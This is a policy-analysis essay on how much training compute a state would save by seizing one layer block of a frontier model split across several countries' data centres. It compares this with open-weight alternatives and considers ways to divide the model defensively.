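The results are less encouraging for either site when the attacker lacked most of the model. In the experiment closest to site A, the customer holds the first six layers, and the developer hides the rest and adds noise to the model's outputs. Six layers are 19% of the layers in Llama 2 7B, almost the same share as one of the four sites. The attacker regained 24.4%, slightly less than the 25.9% it regained with every layer hidden, and solved none of the maths problems. The noise may have hurt, but the attacker with no original layers had clean outputs and also did no better than guessing.

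For site D, the nearest case is Llama 2 7B with its first 16 layers hidden. The attacker held the whole upper half of the model, twice site D's share. The rebuilt model scored 23% on MMLU, again no better than guessing, and zero on maths and code. Neither the first stage nor the last was measurably useful at this training budget, and the experiments don't provide a direct ranking of the two.

How far the single-layer results apply to a state depends on why early layers are hard to replace. One explanation is that every later layer was trained on their exact output, so a substitute has to match it closely. The other is that what they compute takes a lot of training to learn. If the first is right, the main difficulty is matching that output. A state with a frozen site D would face this difficulty in full, and a state with site A would avoid it. The early layers' own work, such as joining fragments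 of words, may take little training to learn. If so, site A's advantage would be avoiding the mismatch, and the 20 layers might save less training than the difficulty of replacing early layers in these tests suggests.

Experiments on BERT also suggest that the top layers are worth least when a network has to learn something new. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* reset the top layers to random weights before training on small tasks, and average results improved on every dataset. Resetting more layers helped further up to a point, after which the benefit levelled off or shrank. <br>

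*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) used narrow tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. A state would want the seized layers for the job they were trained to do, so the paper's result probably understates the value of site D. Tamkin and colleagues' test of three-layer blocks also favoured the early ones.

No experiment has kept only a block of layers from the middle of a model. A state with site B or C would have to build new layers below the block, as with site D, and would also lack the output layer. B is probably better than C because it needs 20 new layers below it rather than 40. C and D are harder to rank. D includes the output layer and has to be joined to new layers on only one side, but its layers mostly refine a prediction that the missing layers would have to supply.

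The most likely order of usefulness is therefore A, then B, then C and D, though no one has tested this with a realistic amount of training. The order also depends on where a frontier model's turning point lies. In a model like Mistral, most of the layers below site D would be hard to replace, and a state that held site A would still lack many of them. In a model like Phi-2, only the first few layers would be hard to replace, and site A would contain all of them.

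## How much compute would rebuilding take?

Site A is probably the most useful stage to seize, but a state deciding whether to rebuild the model also needs to know the price. The usual measure is compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Compute equals the number of tokens the model trains on times the operations that each token takes. The cost of rebuilding, as a share of the cost of training from scratch, is therefore also a product:

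relative cost = r × c

Here r is the token ratio, the number of tokens the state needs to rebuild the model divided by the number it would need to train the same model from scratch to the same quality. Only experiments can determine r. The other factor, c, can be calculated. It is the operations per token in the rebuilding run divided by those in ordinary training, and it falls below 1 if the state can skip some work in the layers it already has. A state that threw the block away would have r = 1 and c = 1, so a sensible state never needs more compute than training from scratch would take. Long and colleagues' ratio of the attacker's compute to the original's is equal to r × c, but they don't split it into factors.

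### What freezing the block saves

Almost all the arithmetic in a transformer consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. Suppose a matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector y = xW, and write g for the gradient of the error with respect to y. For every token, training does three multiplications:

| Step | Calculation | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| forward pass | y = xW | compute the output |
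| gradient for the input | g Wᵀ | pass the error signal down to the layer below |
| gradient for the weights | xᵀ g | show how to change W |

If W has n entries, each step takes n multiplications and about n additions, or 2n operations. The three steps together take 6n, which gives the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. In *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models*, Shen, Walsh and colleagues (2022) write the total training compute as C ≈ 6NBS, where N is the number of weights outside the embedding, B the number of tokens in each update and S the number of updates.

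Freezing a block removes the last step for its weights, because nobody intends to change them. If the block makes up a fraction f of the layers, its share of the work falls from f to 2f/3, so

c = 1 − f/3

With site A, the state can also skip the gradient for the input, since nothing below the block needs an error signal (assuming that the embedding table stays frozen too). Only the forward pass remains, and

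c = 1 − 2f/3

| Share of layers held | c, missing layers beneath the block | c, block is the first stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one quarter | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| one half | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| three quarters | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A state that holds a quarter of the layers saves 8% or 17% of the operations per token. Even with three quarters of the layers, it would save at most half, because all new text must still pass through the frozen part. A state with site A could avoid some of this computation by storing the block's outputs and training on the same text repeatedly. No method can reduce c below 1 − f, however, because the missing layers need all three steps.

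Freezing the weights saves slightly less compute than the table indicates, because attention also multiplies token vectors by one another, and freezing does not reduce that work in a block with new layers beneath it. If the state later unfreezes the block so that old and new layers can adapt to each other, c returns to 1 for the rest of the run.

The state could reduce compute much further by building a smaller model. If redundancy allowed it to use only 40 layers, 20 seized and 20 new, each token would take 42% of the compute it takes in the 80-layer model, or 33% with site A. But a 40-layer model trained from scratch takes 50%, so most of the reduction comes from accepting a smaller model, which a state could do without seizing anything.

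So if a seized block makes rebuilding dramatically cheaper, it must do so by reducing the number of tokens.

### A model with every joint broken

The closest measurement of r comes from Long and colleagues at Pluralis Research, who were testing a defence that keeps changing the form of the vectors passed between stages, so that stages captured at different times don't fit together. To find out what a thief could do with mismatched stages, they treated each layer of Llama 3.2 1B as a stage and scrambled every boundary. The thief had all the layers, but no two neighbouring layers matched.

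The scrambled model's perplexity was above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights. Long and colleagues then trained all of it on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and counted the tokens it needed to reach a perplexity of 20. Meta's original model scores about 19. The scrambled model needed at least 60% as many tokens as a model trained from scratch. Because every weight was being trained, c was 1 and the cost ratio equaled r, about 0.6.

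They tested both Meta's released weights and a copy they had trained themselves on FineWeb, and the 60% minimum held for both. When they continued training to a perplexity of 17, the from-scratch model took about 20 billion tokens, and the scrambled model needed at least 80% as many. When the scrambling also stretched the vectors slightly, the thief saved almost no compute.

The rise from 60% to 80% is what one would expect if the old weights gave a fixed head start. Four billion tokens is a fifth of a 20-billion-token run, and a larger share of the shorter run that reaches a perplexity of 20. If a seized block also gave a fixed head start, r would be very close to 1 for a frontier model, which trains on trillions of tokens. But larger blocks could well save more tokens, and an experiment on one small model can't show how the head start grows with block size.

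The thief had all the layers but no working connection between any two of them. The state has only a quarter of the layers, but its 20 layers still fit together perfectly. It is hard to say whether the missing layers or the intact connections matter more, so 0.6 could be too high or too low for a seizure.

The 60% figure is what one attack used, and the most efficient attack might need far less compute. Long and colleagues tried only one kind of repair, ordinary training of all the weights, and tuned little besides the learning rate. A thief who concentrated on the scrambling might do better. The model has 15 boundaries between layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, so one unknown matrix per boundary comes to about 63 million numbers, against more than a billion weights. The company's business also depends on nobody being able to take the model, so its researchers had little reason to keep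 looking for an attack that needs less compute once they had found one that needs a lot. Even the 60% falls short of the standard Long set in 2024, that extraction should take more computing power than training from scratch.

A less damaged model might take less compute to repair, judging by the best learning rates. With many broken boundaries, the best rate was close to the one for training from scratch, but with only a few it was closer to the much lower rate for adjusting a finished model. The published token counts are for the case with many broken boundaries.

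In an appendix, Long and colleagues consider a case similar to the seizure, in which an attacker gets a large part of the weights, keeps them fixed and trains the rest using some fraction α of the original compute. They do not measure α, but they argue that a value above 0.1 would probably still put the attack out of reach for individuals or groups of attackers, because a tenth of a very large run is still a lot of compute. That may be enough protection for a company worried about dishonest volunteers, but a government might well be able to afford a tenth of a frontier run.

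### Growing a small model into a large one

Developers sometimes train a small model first and then add layers to it, because small models learn quickly at the beginning and need less compute per token. *Stacking as Accelerated Gradient Descent* (2024) describes adding layers in stages and training the new ones, sometimes along with the old ones, before adding more. Stacking is a particular way of choosing starting weights for the added layers. The paper reports that it greatly speeds up the training of deep transformers, but notes that there is no good theoretical understanding of why.

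Shen and colleagues measured how much compute they saved by growing a small trained model into a larger one. The small model supplies some trained layers for the larger one, as a seized block would. They built a model the size of GPT-2 Large, with 768 million parameters, by starting with fewer layers and adding new ones between them. Each new layer initially passed its input through unchanged, so adding it did not change the model's predictions. The table shows the compute saved compared with training the full-size model from scratch to the same loss.

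| How the model grew | Baseline of 5,000 updates | 10,000 updates | 14,000 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| doubled its layers once | 37.0% | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| quadrupled its layers once | 22.5% | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| doubled its layers twice | 30.0% | 14.5% | 10.4% |

The percentage savings shrink quickly as the baseline trains for longer. For the model that doubled twice, the savings are worth about 1,500, 1,450 and 1,460 updates at the three baseline lengths, so the head start hardly changed while the run nearly tripled in length. The scrambled Llama showed signs of the same pattern, and here three measurements support it. Shen and colleagues suggest stopping at around 10,000 updates, after which further training improves the model too little to justify the compute. If they are right, the large savings in the first column are for models that stopped training too early.

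The row for quadrupling looks most like the seizure, since it starts with a quarter of the layers. But the small model in that experiment was complete. It had its own embedding and output layer and could already predict text before the new layers were added. The state's block can't predict anything by itself, so in this respect the experiment makes the seized block look more useful than it is.

In another respect it understates what the state would gain. The savings already subtract the compute used to train the small model, whereas the state's only expense for its block is the seizure. The block also comes from a much longer run than any in the table and was trained as part of a full-depth model. It is unclear how much these advantages would help, because a small model trained for longer can be a worse starting point. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier study that grew BERT by copying its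 layers and found that this saved compute only if it happened before a certain number of updates.

Shen and colleagues also found that resetting the optimiser state to zero made the loss very unstable right after they grew the model. A government that seized the site during training would have the optimiser state for its block. But that state would reflect how the old model was changing, and the gradients reaching the block through 60 random layers would be quite different. If the block stays frozen, the optimiser state is of no use.

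### Pruning half a model and retraining it

The best data on how many training tokens reusing old layers can save come from pruning. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed 16 of the 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained the rest on 10 to 500 billion tokens of web text. They compared the results with the same 16-layer design trained from random weights on the same amounts of text.

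They did this with two parent models of the same design. One was Meta's released Llama 3.1 8B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and the researchers trained the other themselves on 200 billion tokens. They chose which layers to remove with the depth version of the Minitron method, which tries removing each possible run of consecutive layers and picks the run whose removal does the least damage. The table gives perplexity on C4, another collection of web text.

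| Training tokens | From scratch | Pruned from the 200-billion-token parent | Pruned from Meta's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 billion | 19.40 | 15.40 | 15.07 |
| 50 billion | 16.90 | 15.34 | 14.42 |
| 250 billion | 14.78 | 13.87 | 13.72 |
| 500 billion | 14.15 | 13.59 | 13.46 |

This table gives rough values of r if we compare how many tokens the pruned and from-scratch models needed to reach the same result. With Meta's parent, the pruned model did better after 50 billion tokens than the from-scratch model did after 250 billion, so r was below 0.2. With the weaker parent, 50 billion tokens matched about 160 billion from scratch, so r was about 0.3. Both pruned models were better at 250 billion tokens than the from-scratch model was at 500 billion, so r was still below 0.5, though without a longer baseline it isn't clear how far below.

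These values are much lower than the 0.6 from the scrambled Llama, even though the pruned models had to recover from serious damage. Pruning raised the perplexity of Meta's model on C4 from 9.9 to 532. Even more severe damage made little difference. When Xu and colleagues made every layer narrower instead of removing layers, the 200-billion-token parent's perplexity rose to about 24,700, but 50 billion tokens of retraining brought it down to 14.6. The same design trained from scratch had reached only 14.4 after 250 billion tokens, which puts r just above 0.2.

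That result weakens one of the arguments from the last section. Huang and colleagues found that the higher a model's loss was right after the damage, the less of its ability an attacker would regain. Their attackers trained on millions of tokens, while Xu and colleagues used billions, and with that much text the initial loss was a poor predictor of recovery. A seized block surrounded by random layers will certainly start out useless, but it may not stay useless after training.

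The parent model's strength made surprisingly little difference. Meta's model had trained on about 75 times as much text as the researchers' own, but after 500 billion tokens of retraining, the two pruned models had perplexities of 13.46 and 13.59. A seized block from a very long training run may not be worth much more to the state than one from a shorter run. The comparison is imperfect because Meta used a different mix of text, and the retraining text came from the same collection that the researchers' parent had trained on.

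### When only a quarter of the layers remain

The low values of r come from models that kept half their layers. Xu and colleagues also made deeper cuts, and compared each pruned model with one of the same size trained from scratch, both on 50 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of common sense, science and reading. All the pruned models came from the 200-billion-token parent.

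| Layers kept, out of 32 | Perplexity, from scratch | Perplexity, pruned | Accuracy, from scratch | Accuracy, pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 16.90 | 15.34 | 60.7% | 64.4% |
| 8 | 20.23 | 19.35 | 55.2% | 56.4% |
| 4 | 24.57 | 24.41 | 51.0% | 51.7% |
| 2 | 30.79 | 30.79 | 48.3% | 48.1% |

With 8 layers, the same share as one of the four sites holds, the inherited weights lowered perplexity by only about 4% and raised accuracy by 1.2 points. With 2 layers they gave no benefit. Xu and colleagues varied the length of training only for the 16-layer models, so the table has no value of r for a quarter of the layers, but the small gains with 8 layers suggest that r is considerably closer to 1 than for half of them.

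The advantage might shrink for a reason that doesn't apply to the state. An 8-layer model has 2.8 billion parameters, and 50 billion tokens may be nearly all it can use. Two models close to the best performance their size allows will score about the same, whatever they started from. An 80-layer frontier model can perform much better, so its 20 seized layers would have more room to help.

In most other ways, this experiment is easier than rebuilding a model after a seizure. As in the earlier pruning studies, the researchers chose which layers to keep and left the embedding table and output layer in place. Probably the most important difference is that the pruned models contained no new layers. Retraining had to smooth one join between trained layers, whereas the state would have to train 60 layers from random weights. If trained neighbours help a layer learn, as Tamkin and colleagues suggested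 for BERT, nearly every layer in a pruned model has that help, but almost none of the state's new layers would.

The pruning tests could also understate the value of a block, because the researchers retrained the pruned models only on plain text. Minitron's developers instead trained the small model to imitate a complete one. Xu and colleagues found that a model trained from scratch beat one with layers removed when it got as many tokens as the parent's training and the retraining combined, and they say imitation could narrow or close that gap. The state can't query the original model, but it could train the rebuilt model to imitate an open-weight one. That would also help a model trained from scratch, so it might reduce the compute needed for both without changing r.

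The way the researchers shrank the model also mattered. Removing whole layers preserved the least of the original model's ability, and narrowing every layer preserved more. A model narrowed to 1.5 billion parameters was still 5.1 points more accurate than its counterpart trained from scratch, while a model cut to that size by removing all but 2 layers had no lead left. Sheared LLaMA, a method that learns which layers, channels and attention heads to drop, stayed at least 2.6 points ahead even after 500 billion tokens. Trained weights seem to help most when a little of every layer survives. Splitting a model by depth instead leaves the state with some layers whole and none of the others. If the pattern holds for seizures, this is a point in favour of splitting custody by layers.

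### The price of a frontier model

The formula can now give a rough figure for the compute. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Suppose a joint project used that many to train the 80-layer model over 90 days, with a quarter of its chips at each of four sites. A state then seizes site B, C or D with its chips in working order. For that state, f = 1/4, so c = 0.92, and it has a quarter of the original chips.

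| r | Basis | Operations needed | Days, sites B to D | Days, site A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | the block saves no tokens | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 330 | 300 |
| 0.6 | the scrambled Llama 3.2 1B | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 198 | 180 |
| 0.1 | assumption, no measurement | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 33 | 30 |

Without the block, the same chips would take 360 days. If r is 1, the seizure saves the state a month or two, and if r is 0.1, the state has a model within about five weeks. The 0.1 is an assumption, chosen to show what a successful shortcut would mean. The lowest figures from the pruning tests come close to it, but those models had kept half their layers and both ends of the stack. Newer frontier models have probably used more than 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That would raise the figures in the third column but not the number of days, which depends only on the state's share of the original chips.

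The absolute numbers matter for a state that uses its own chips. Long puts the theoretical peak of 350,000 NVIDIA H100 chips at about 350 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 10¹⁵ per chip. If training achieves a third of that peak, the original 90-day run needed about 190,000 H100s, or about 48,000 at each site. The table below shows how long two other stocks of chips would take.

| Chips | From scratch | r = 0.6 | r = 0.1 |
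| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 79,000 H100s (Abecassis and colleagues' count for the G7 countries other than the United States) | 220 days | 121 days | 20 days |
| 5,000 H100s | 9.5 years | 5.2 years | 10 months |

A group of countries with 79,000 chips could train the model from scratch in about seven months, so having the block would only save it some time. For a country with 5,000 chips, rebuilding would take too long to be practical if r is 0.6, but would be feasible if r is 0.1. Splitting a model by layers therefore protects best against states with few chips, and only if r is high.

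The estimates cover only one successful run and leave out the compute the state would first need to work out how to do it. Xu and colleagues tried five learning rates for each experiment and kept the best, and the right settings for a frozen block inside a new 80-layer model are unknown. Short trials on smaller models could find some of them, but settings that work at small scale can still fail in the full run.

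They also treat the whole run as learning to predict text. Developers now spend a good part of their compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good answers. None of the experiments above measured how much compute a seized block would save in that phase. The state would need a working base model before starting it, and by then the block would have provided most of its benefit. My guess is that r for this phase is close to 1, which would make the true saving smaller than the table implies. But the layers of a finished model carry some effects of its reinforcement learning, and a state might recover some of them without repeating that training.

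The definition of r also assumes that the state wants a model as good as the original, and the last small gain in quality takes a lot of compute. When Xu and colleagues trained their 16-layer model from scratch, raising the training text from 50 to 250 billion tokens lowered its loss from 2.64 to 2.49. Another 250 billion lowered it by only 0.02. A state that accepted the slightly worse model would halve its compute, a larger saving than the thief got from the scrambled layers in Long and colleagues' test. It could do this without a seized block, but the block might be more useful to such a state. The head start makes up a larger share of a short training run, so r is lower for a modest target than for an ambitious one.

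### How to measure r

The test proposed earlier, in which researchers keep 20 consecutive layers of an open 80-layer model and retrain the rest, would measure r for one model at one level of quality. To extrapolate to a frontier model, they would also need to know how r changes with model size. They could run the test on open models with about 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, keeping a quarter of the layers each time, which for the Llama models would be 4 of 16, 8 of 32 and 20 of 80.

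At each size, the researchers would repeat the frozen and unfrozen runs for each of the four stages. The from-scratch run needs as much tuning as the others, or the block will look better than it is. It also has to continue until it matches the best rebuilt model, which the pruning data lacked at 500 billion tokens. The researchers should then report the tokens each run needed to reach several levels of perplexity. A single level isn't enough, because r for the scrambled Llama rose from 0.6 to 0.8 as the target became harder.

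Perplexity alone might also give too optimistic a picture. In the pruning and hidden-layer experiments, maths and programming recovered most slowly, and they are among the main reasons to want a frontier model. A separate r for each would be more informative, even if noisier.

Open models are convenient parents, but nobody outside Meta knows exactly what text it used to train Llama, and a different mix of text can change the result. Long and colleagues and Xu and colleagues therefore also trained their own parent models on public text. That becomes expensive at 70 billion parameters, so the researchers may have to rely on the released weights.

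The smaller tests take little compute by the standards of the field. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations, or one forty-thousandth of the Grok 4 estimate. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 6 × 10²³. A thousand H100s could do one such run in about three weeks, and the full set of positions would need up to nine. Although that is a lot of compute for a university, it is very little for governments that plan to put billions into a shared model and rely on the split to protect it.

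If r fell steadily from the smallest model to the largest, splitting by layers would protect frontier models less than the small tests suggest. The project's members should know that before they build the sites. If r stayed near 1 for every model size and stage, they could have some confidence that a seized stage is worth little more than its chips. They would still have to extrapolate to frontier models, because the largest of these runs would use less than a five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute.

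## Would an open-weight model be a better starting point?

The token ratio compares rebuilding with training from scratch, but the state could instead download a complete open-weight model on the day of the seizure, start using it almost at once, and devote all its chips to improving it. The held block is useful only if the model the state builds around it is better than that improved open-weight model. Open-weight models also keep improving during the months of rebuilding, so the state has to finish before a developer releases one as good as the model it is trying to restore.

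### How far open models trail closed ones

Most estimates measure the gap in time. Researchers take an open model's score, find the first closed model that scored as high, and count the days between the two releases.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models that were four months older. In a simulated attack on a company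 network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

Some newer estimates are higher than these, and others are lower. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its studies, includes one from September 2026 that found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied the ECI method to hacking benchmarks. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and found a lag of about three months.

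| Estimate | Date | Measure | Lag of the best open model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | average lag | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | hacking benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general ability | 93 days |

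The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had replaced it. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, which may be the relevant figure for a government that doesn't want to depend on Chinese software. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites tests in which Chinese models were easier to hijack than American ones, and in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code for certain users.

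Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026) suggests that the gap could widen to as much as nine months because Chinese developers are losing access to rented American chips. That figure is a journalist's projection. Open developers may also train towards well-known benchmarks, which would make the gap in real work wider than their scores suggest.

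All the measured lags are for gaps that open models have already closed. The state needs to know how long open models will take to match the seized model, which nobody can observe yet. AISI warns that its figure doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### Finishing before the next release

Let g be the number of months by which open models trail the public frontier, and T the number of months that rebuilding takes. Let u be how far the seized model was ahead of the best public model on the day of the seizure. Then, if the lag stays constant,

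months ahead of open models = u + g − T

A negative result means open models had already caught up by the time the state finished rebuilding. Suppose first that the seized model was as good as the best public one, so u is zero. The table uses the last section's rebuilding times for sites B to D, with each site using its own chips, and counts a month as 30 days.

| r | Time to rebuild | Open models trail by 4 months | By 7 months | By 9 months |
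| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 33 days | 87 days ahead | 177 days ahead | 237 days ahead |
| 0.6 | 198 days | 78 days too late | 12 days ahead | 72 days ahead |
| 1 | 330 days | 210 days too late | 120 days too late | 60 days too late |

With a lag of four months, the state gains nothing unless r is below about 0.36. With a lag of seven months, the threshold is 0.64. Site A raises both thresholds by about a tenth. The pruned models that kept half their layers would have met the four-month threshold, but the small gains for those that kept a quarter suggest a much higher r.

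The real deadline is tighter because the rebuilding times leave out trial runs. If the project had released its model three months before the seizure, the state would also have three months less.

The comparison matters most for a country with few chips. With 5,000 H100s, rebuilding would take ten months even at an r of 0.1, and by then, on every estimate above, the country could download an open model at least as good. With the 79,000 chips of the smaller G7 members, it would finish in 20 days at an r of 0.1 and 121 days at 0.6. The longer time is about as long as it would wait for an equivalent open model if open models are four months behind.

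### What the same chips could do with an open model

The state could do more with an open-weight model than wait for the next release. The chips at one seized site could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations a day. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which those chips could perform in about four days.

Further training can improve a finished model a lot. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 in August 2026 without changing the base model of GLM-5.2, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. It added practice tasks and computing power to the post-training, the phase after a model has learned to predict text. By Z.ai's own figures, the score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and the score on a test of command-line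 work rose from 4.6 to 28.3. Even with this training, GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind on Barry's measure.

Closed models seem to have their largest lead in hacking. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that a joint British and American test reached the same conclusion about Moonshot's later Kimi K3, though it beat GLM-5.2. If Z.ai's account is right, much of this skill comes from post-training, where the block probably saves least, so hacking may be a weaker reason for a state to rebuild a seized model than it first appears.

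### Gains in training efficiency

Better training methods also reduce the value of the block. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). At that rate, methods become about 2.8 times as efficient each year.

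At that rate, a block that cuts the tokens by 40% saves as much compute as six months of progress in methods. A block with an r of 0.1 saves as much as about 27 months of progress (17 to 46 months within the interval). The seized layers fix the length of the vectors and the design of a quarter of the stack, so a state that keeps them can't adopt a new architecture freely, though it could still use better text and training settings. The comparison helps the defenders only if the state knows the new methods, and developers keep some of them secret.

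The compute figures in Epoch AI's table suggest even faster gains, but they are harder to interpret.

| Closed model | Compute | ECI | Open model | Compute | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

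The open models matched the closed ones with an eighth of the compute after three months, and with about an eighty-sixth after less than seven. Better methods can't explain most of that difference. Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 estimate speculative, and the compute figures cover only the final training runs, not the experiments. Open developers may also have trained on closed models' answers, a practice called distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that many observers attribute Chinese progress to distillation, although several of the laboratories deny this.

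Even so, the last section used the Grok 4 figure to estimate the compute needed for rebuilding. At an r of 0.1, rebuilding a model of that size would take about eight times the compute that went into Kimi K2.5, which scores about as well. A state with a competent team might do better to copy an efficient open developer than to finish a seized model that takes much more compute.

### A model that nobody has released

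The comparison so far assumes that the seized model is no better than the best one on sale. But a joint government project might keep its strongest model to itself, in which case u could be large. The lags above count only public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the seized model were six months ahead of the public frontier and open models trailed that frontier by four months, the state would have ten months before open models caught up with the seized one. With an r of 0.6, it would finish in about six and a half months and stay ahead of open models for three and a half. With an r of 1, it would still finish about a month after they caught up.

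Secrecy could also lengthen g. If distillation has helped open developers keep up, they would lose that help with a model that nobody outside the project can query. They would have to rediscover its methods, which might take much longer than four months.

A site is less useful if the state seizes it partway through training, because its layers are only partly trained and the model the state hopes to restore doesn't exist yet.

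### If open releases stop

The baseline also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights, and some have become more reluctant. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk from September 2026, includes Meta among its examples. Meta published its Llama models but kept their successor, Muse Spark, closed. Delays between announcing a model and publishing its weights have grown. Moonshot and Alibaba have tightened the licences of their largest models, though licence terms are unlikely to deter a government that has just raided a data centre. Tom's Hardware adds that Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only as an online service.

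American releases are no more dependable. The Manhattan Institute describes them as voluntary and one-off, and the leading laboratories don't even publish their older models. It proposes exempting laboratories from some antitrust rules if they agree to publish capable models on a regular schedule. This policy would give every state a better model to start from, which would make seized blocks less valuable.

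Nobody can withdraw weights that are already public, so if developers stopped releasing new ones, the open-weight baseline would stay at its current level. The seized model's lead would then shrink only as fast as the state could improve the last open models itself.

### A ban on training elsewhere

Forethought's proposed treaty would tend to have the same effect. Members would ban frontier training outside the joint project, and non-members would have to stop such training to receive cheap access to the project's models and a share of its equity. The project would also fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

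The ban would bind only the countries that accept it, and Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. Forethought would encourage China to join but assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founding member. If China stayed out, its companies could keep publishing models, and the baseline would continue to rise.

If China accepted the ban, the baseline might stay far behind for years. If developers outside the project could use no more compute than before but kept improving their methods at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, they would need about 13 months to match a training run three times larger and about 27 months to match one ten times larger. Even a state that rebuilt slowly would then finish well ahead of them.

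In that case the main alternative is training from scratch on the seized chips. The block saves a month or two if r is 1, and about five and a half months at sites B to D if r is 0.6. A state using 79,000 H100s of its own would need six years to train a model from scratch with ten times Grok 4's training compute. With the block, it would need a little over three years if r is 0.6, or about seven months if r is 0.1.

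A weak open baseline therefore doesn't make the block valuable if r is high, because the state then gains little beyond the chips themselves. The block is worth most when r is low and the project's model is both well ahead of public ones and closed to outside users. A treaty with an effective ban on other frontier training would extend that lead and so increase what the split has to protect.

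## How can a model be divided so that one seized stage is worth less?

The partners in a joint project have little control over what open-weight developers release, but they decide where to cut their own model. Instead of four equal blocks of 20 layers, they could use more sites, spread the early layers over several countries, or give each site non-consecutive layers from throughout the stack. These choices affect what a seizure yields and how much data has to cross borders.

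### More sites with fewer layers each

With eight sites, each would hold ten layers. The most certain benefit is that a government that seizes one site would get half as many chips as it would with four sites. Training the model from scratch would take 720 days on an eighth of the project's chips, compared with 360 days on a quarter. Keeping the seized block frozen would shorten this to about 690 days if the block saves no tokens (r = 1). To finish before open models that trail by four months catch up, the government would need an r below about 0.17, compared with 0.36 with four sites. But if it has plenty of chips elsewhere, the split would only reduce the number of layers it gets.

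Seizing ten layers should also save fewer training tokens than seizing 20. The best evidence is Xu and colleagues' pruning tests, in which inherited weights helped less as fewer layers remained.

Adding sites involves more governments, and any of them could seize its site or stop the project. If two neighbouring hosts pooled their blocks, they would again hold a quarter of the model.

The location of the chips also limits the partners' choice of stage sizes. Every layer needs about the same amount of computing, and a pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so a site with half the layers needs half the chips. Forethought's plan puts half of the project's computing power in the United States. If the layers were divided in proportion to the chips, American sites would hold 40 of the 80, the same fraction kept by the pruned models with the lowest r. The project could give the United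 States a smaller block and use the spare American chips for experiments on smaller models, but the main run would then take longer.

### Dividing the early layers

Attackers who tried to rebuild hidden layers had the most trouble with the early ones, so site A, which holds them, is probably the best site to seize. The partners could put site A in a country that is unlikely to seize it, or in one with so many chips that a head start would hardly matter. But the country with the most chips may also be the one the others trust least.

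Another option is to place the boundaries closer together at the bottom of the stack, so that two or three countries share the first 20 layers. This adds only a boundary or two, but nobody knows how far up the critical layers go, and the turning point differed widely among the models that Huang and colleagues attacked. A developer can locate it only in a trained model, when the sites already have their layers. Moving a boundary then would give some layers to a new host, but the old host could keep a copy, so the first division is effectively permanent.

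Since those attackers trained on very little text, sharing out the early layers is a cheap precaution and not a proven defence.

### What crosses a boundary

At each boundary, the lower stage sends its output vectors up and the upper stage sends gradients of the same size back, as *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) gives the communication time for one training step:

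seconds = 2(K − 1) × tokens × width × bytes × ρ / B

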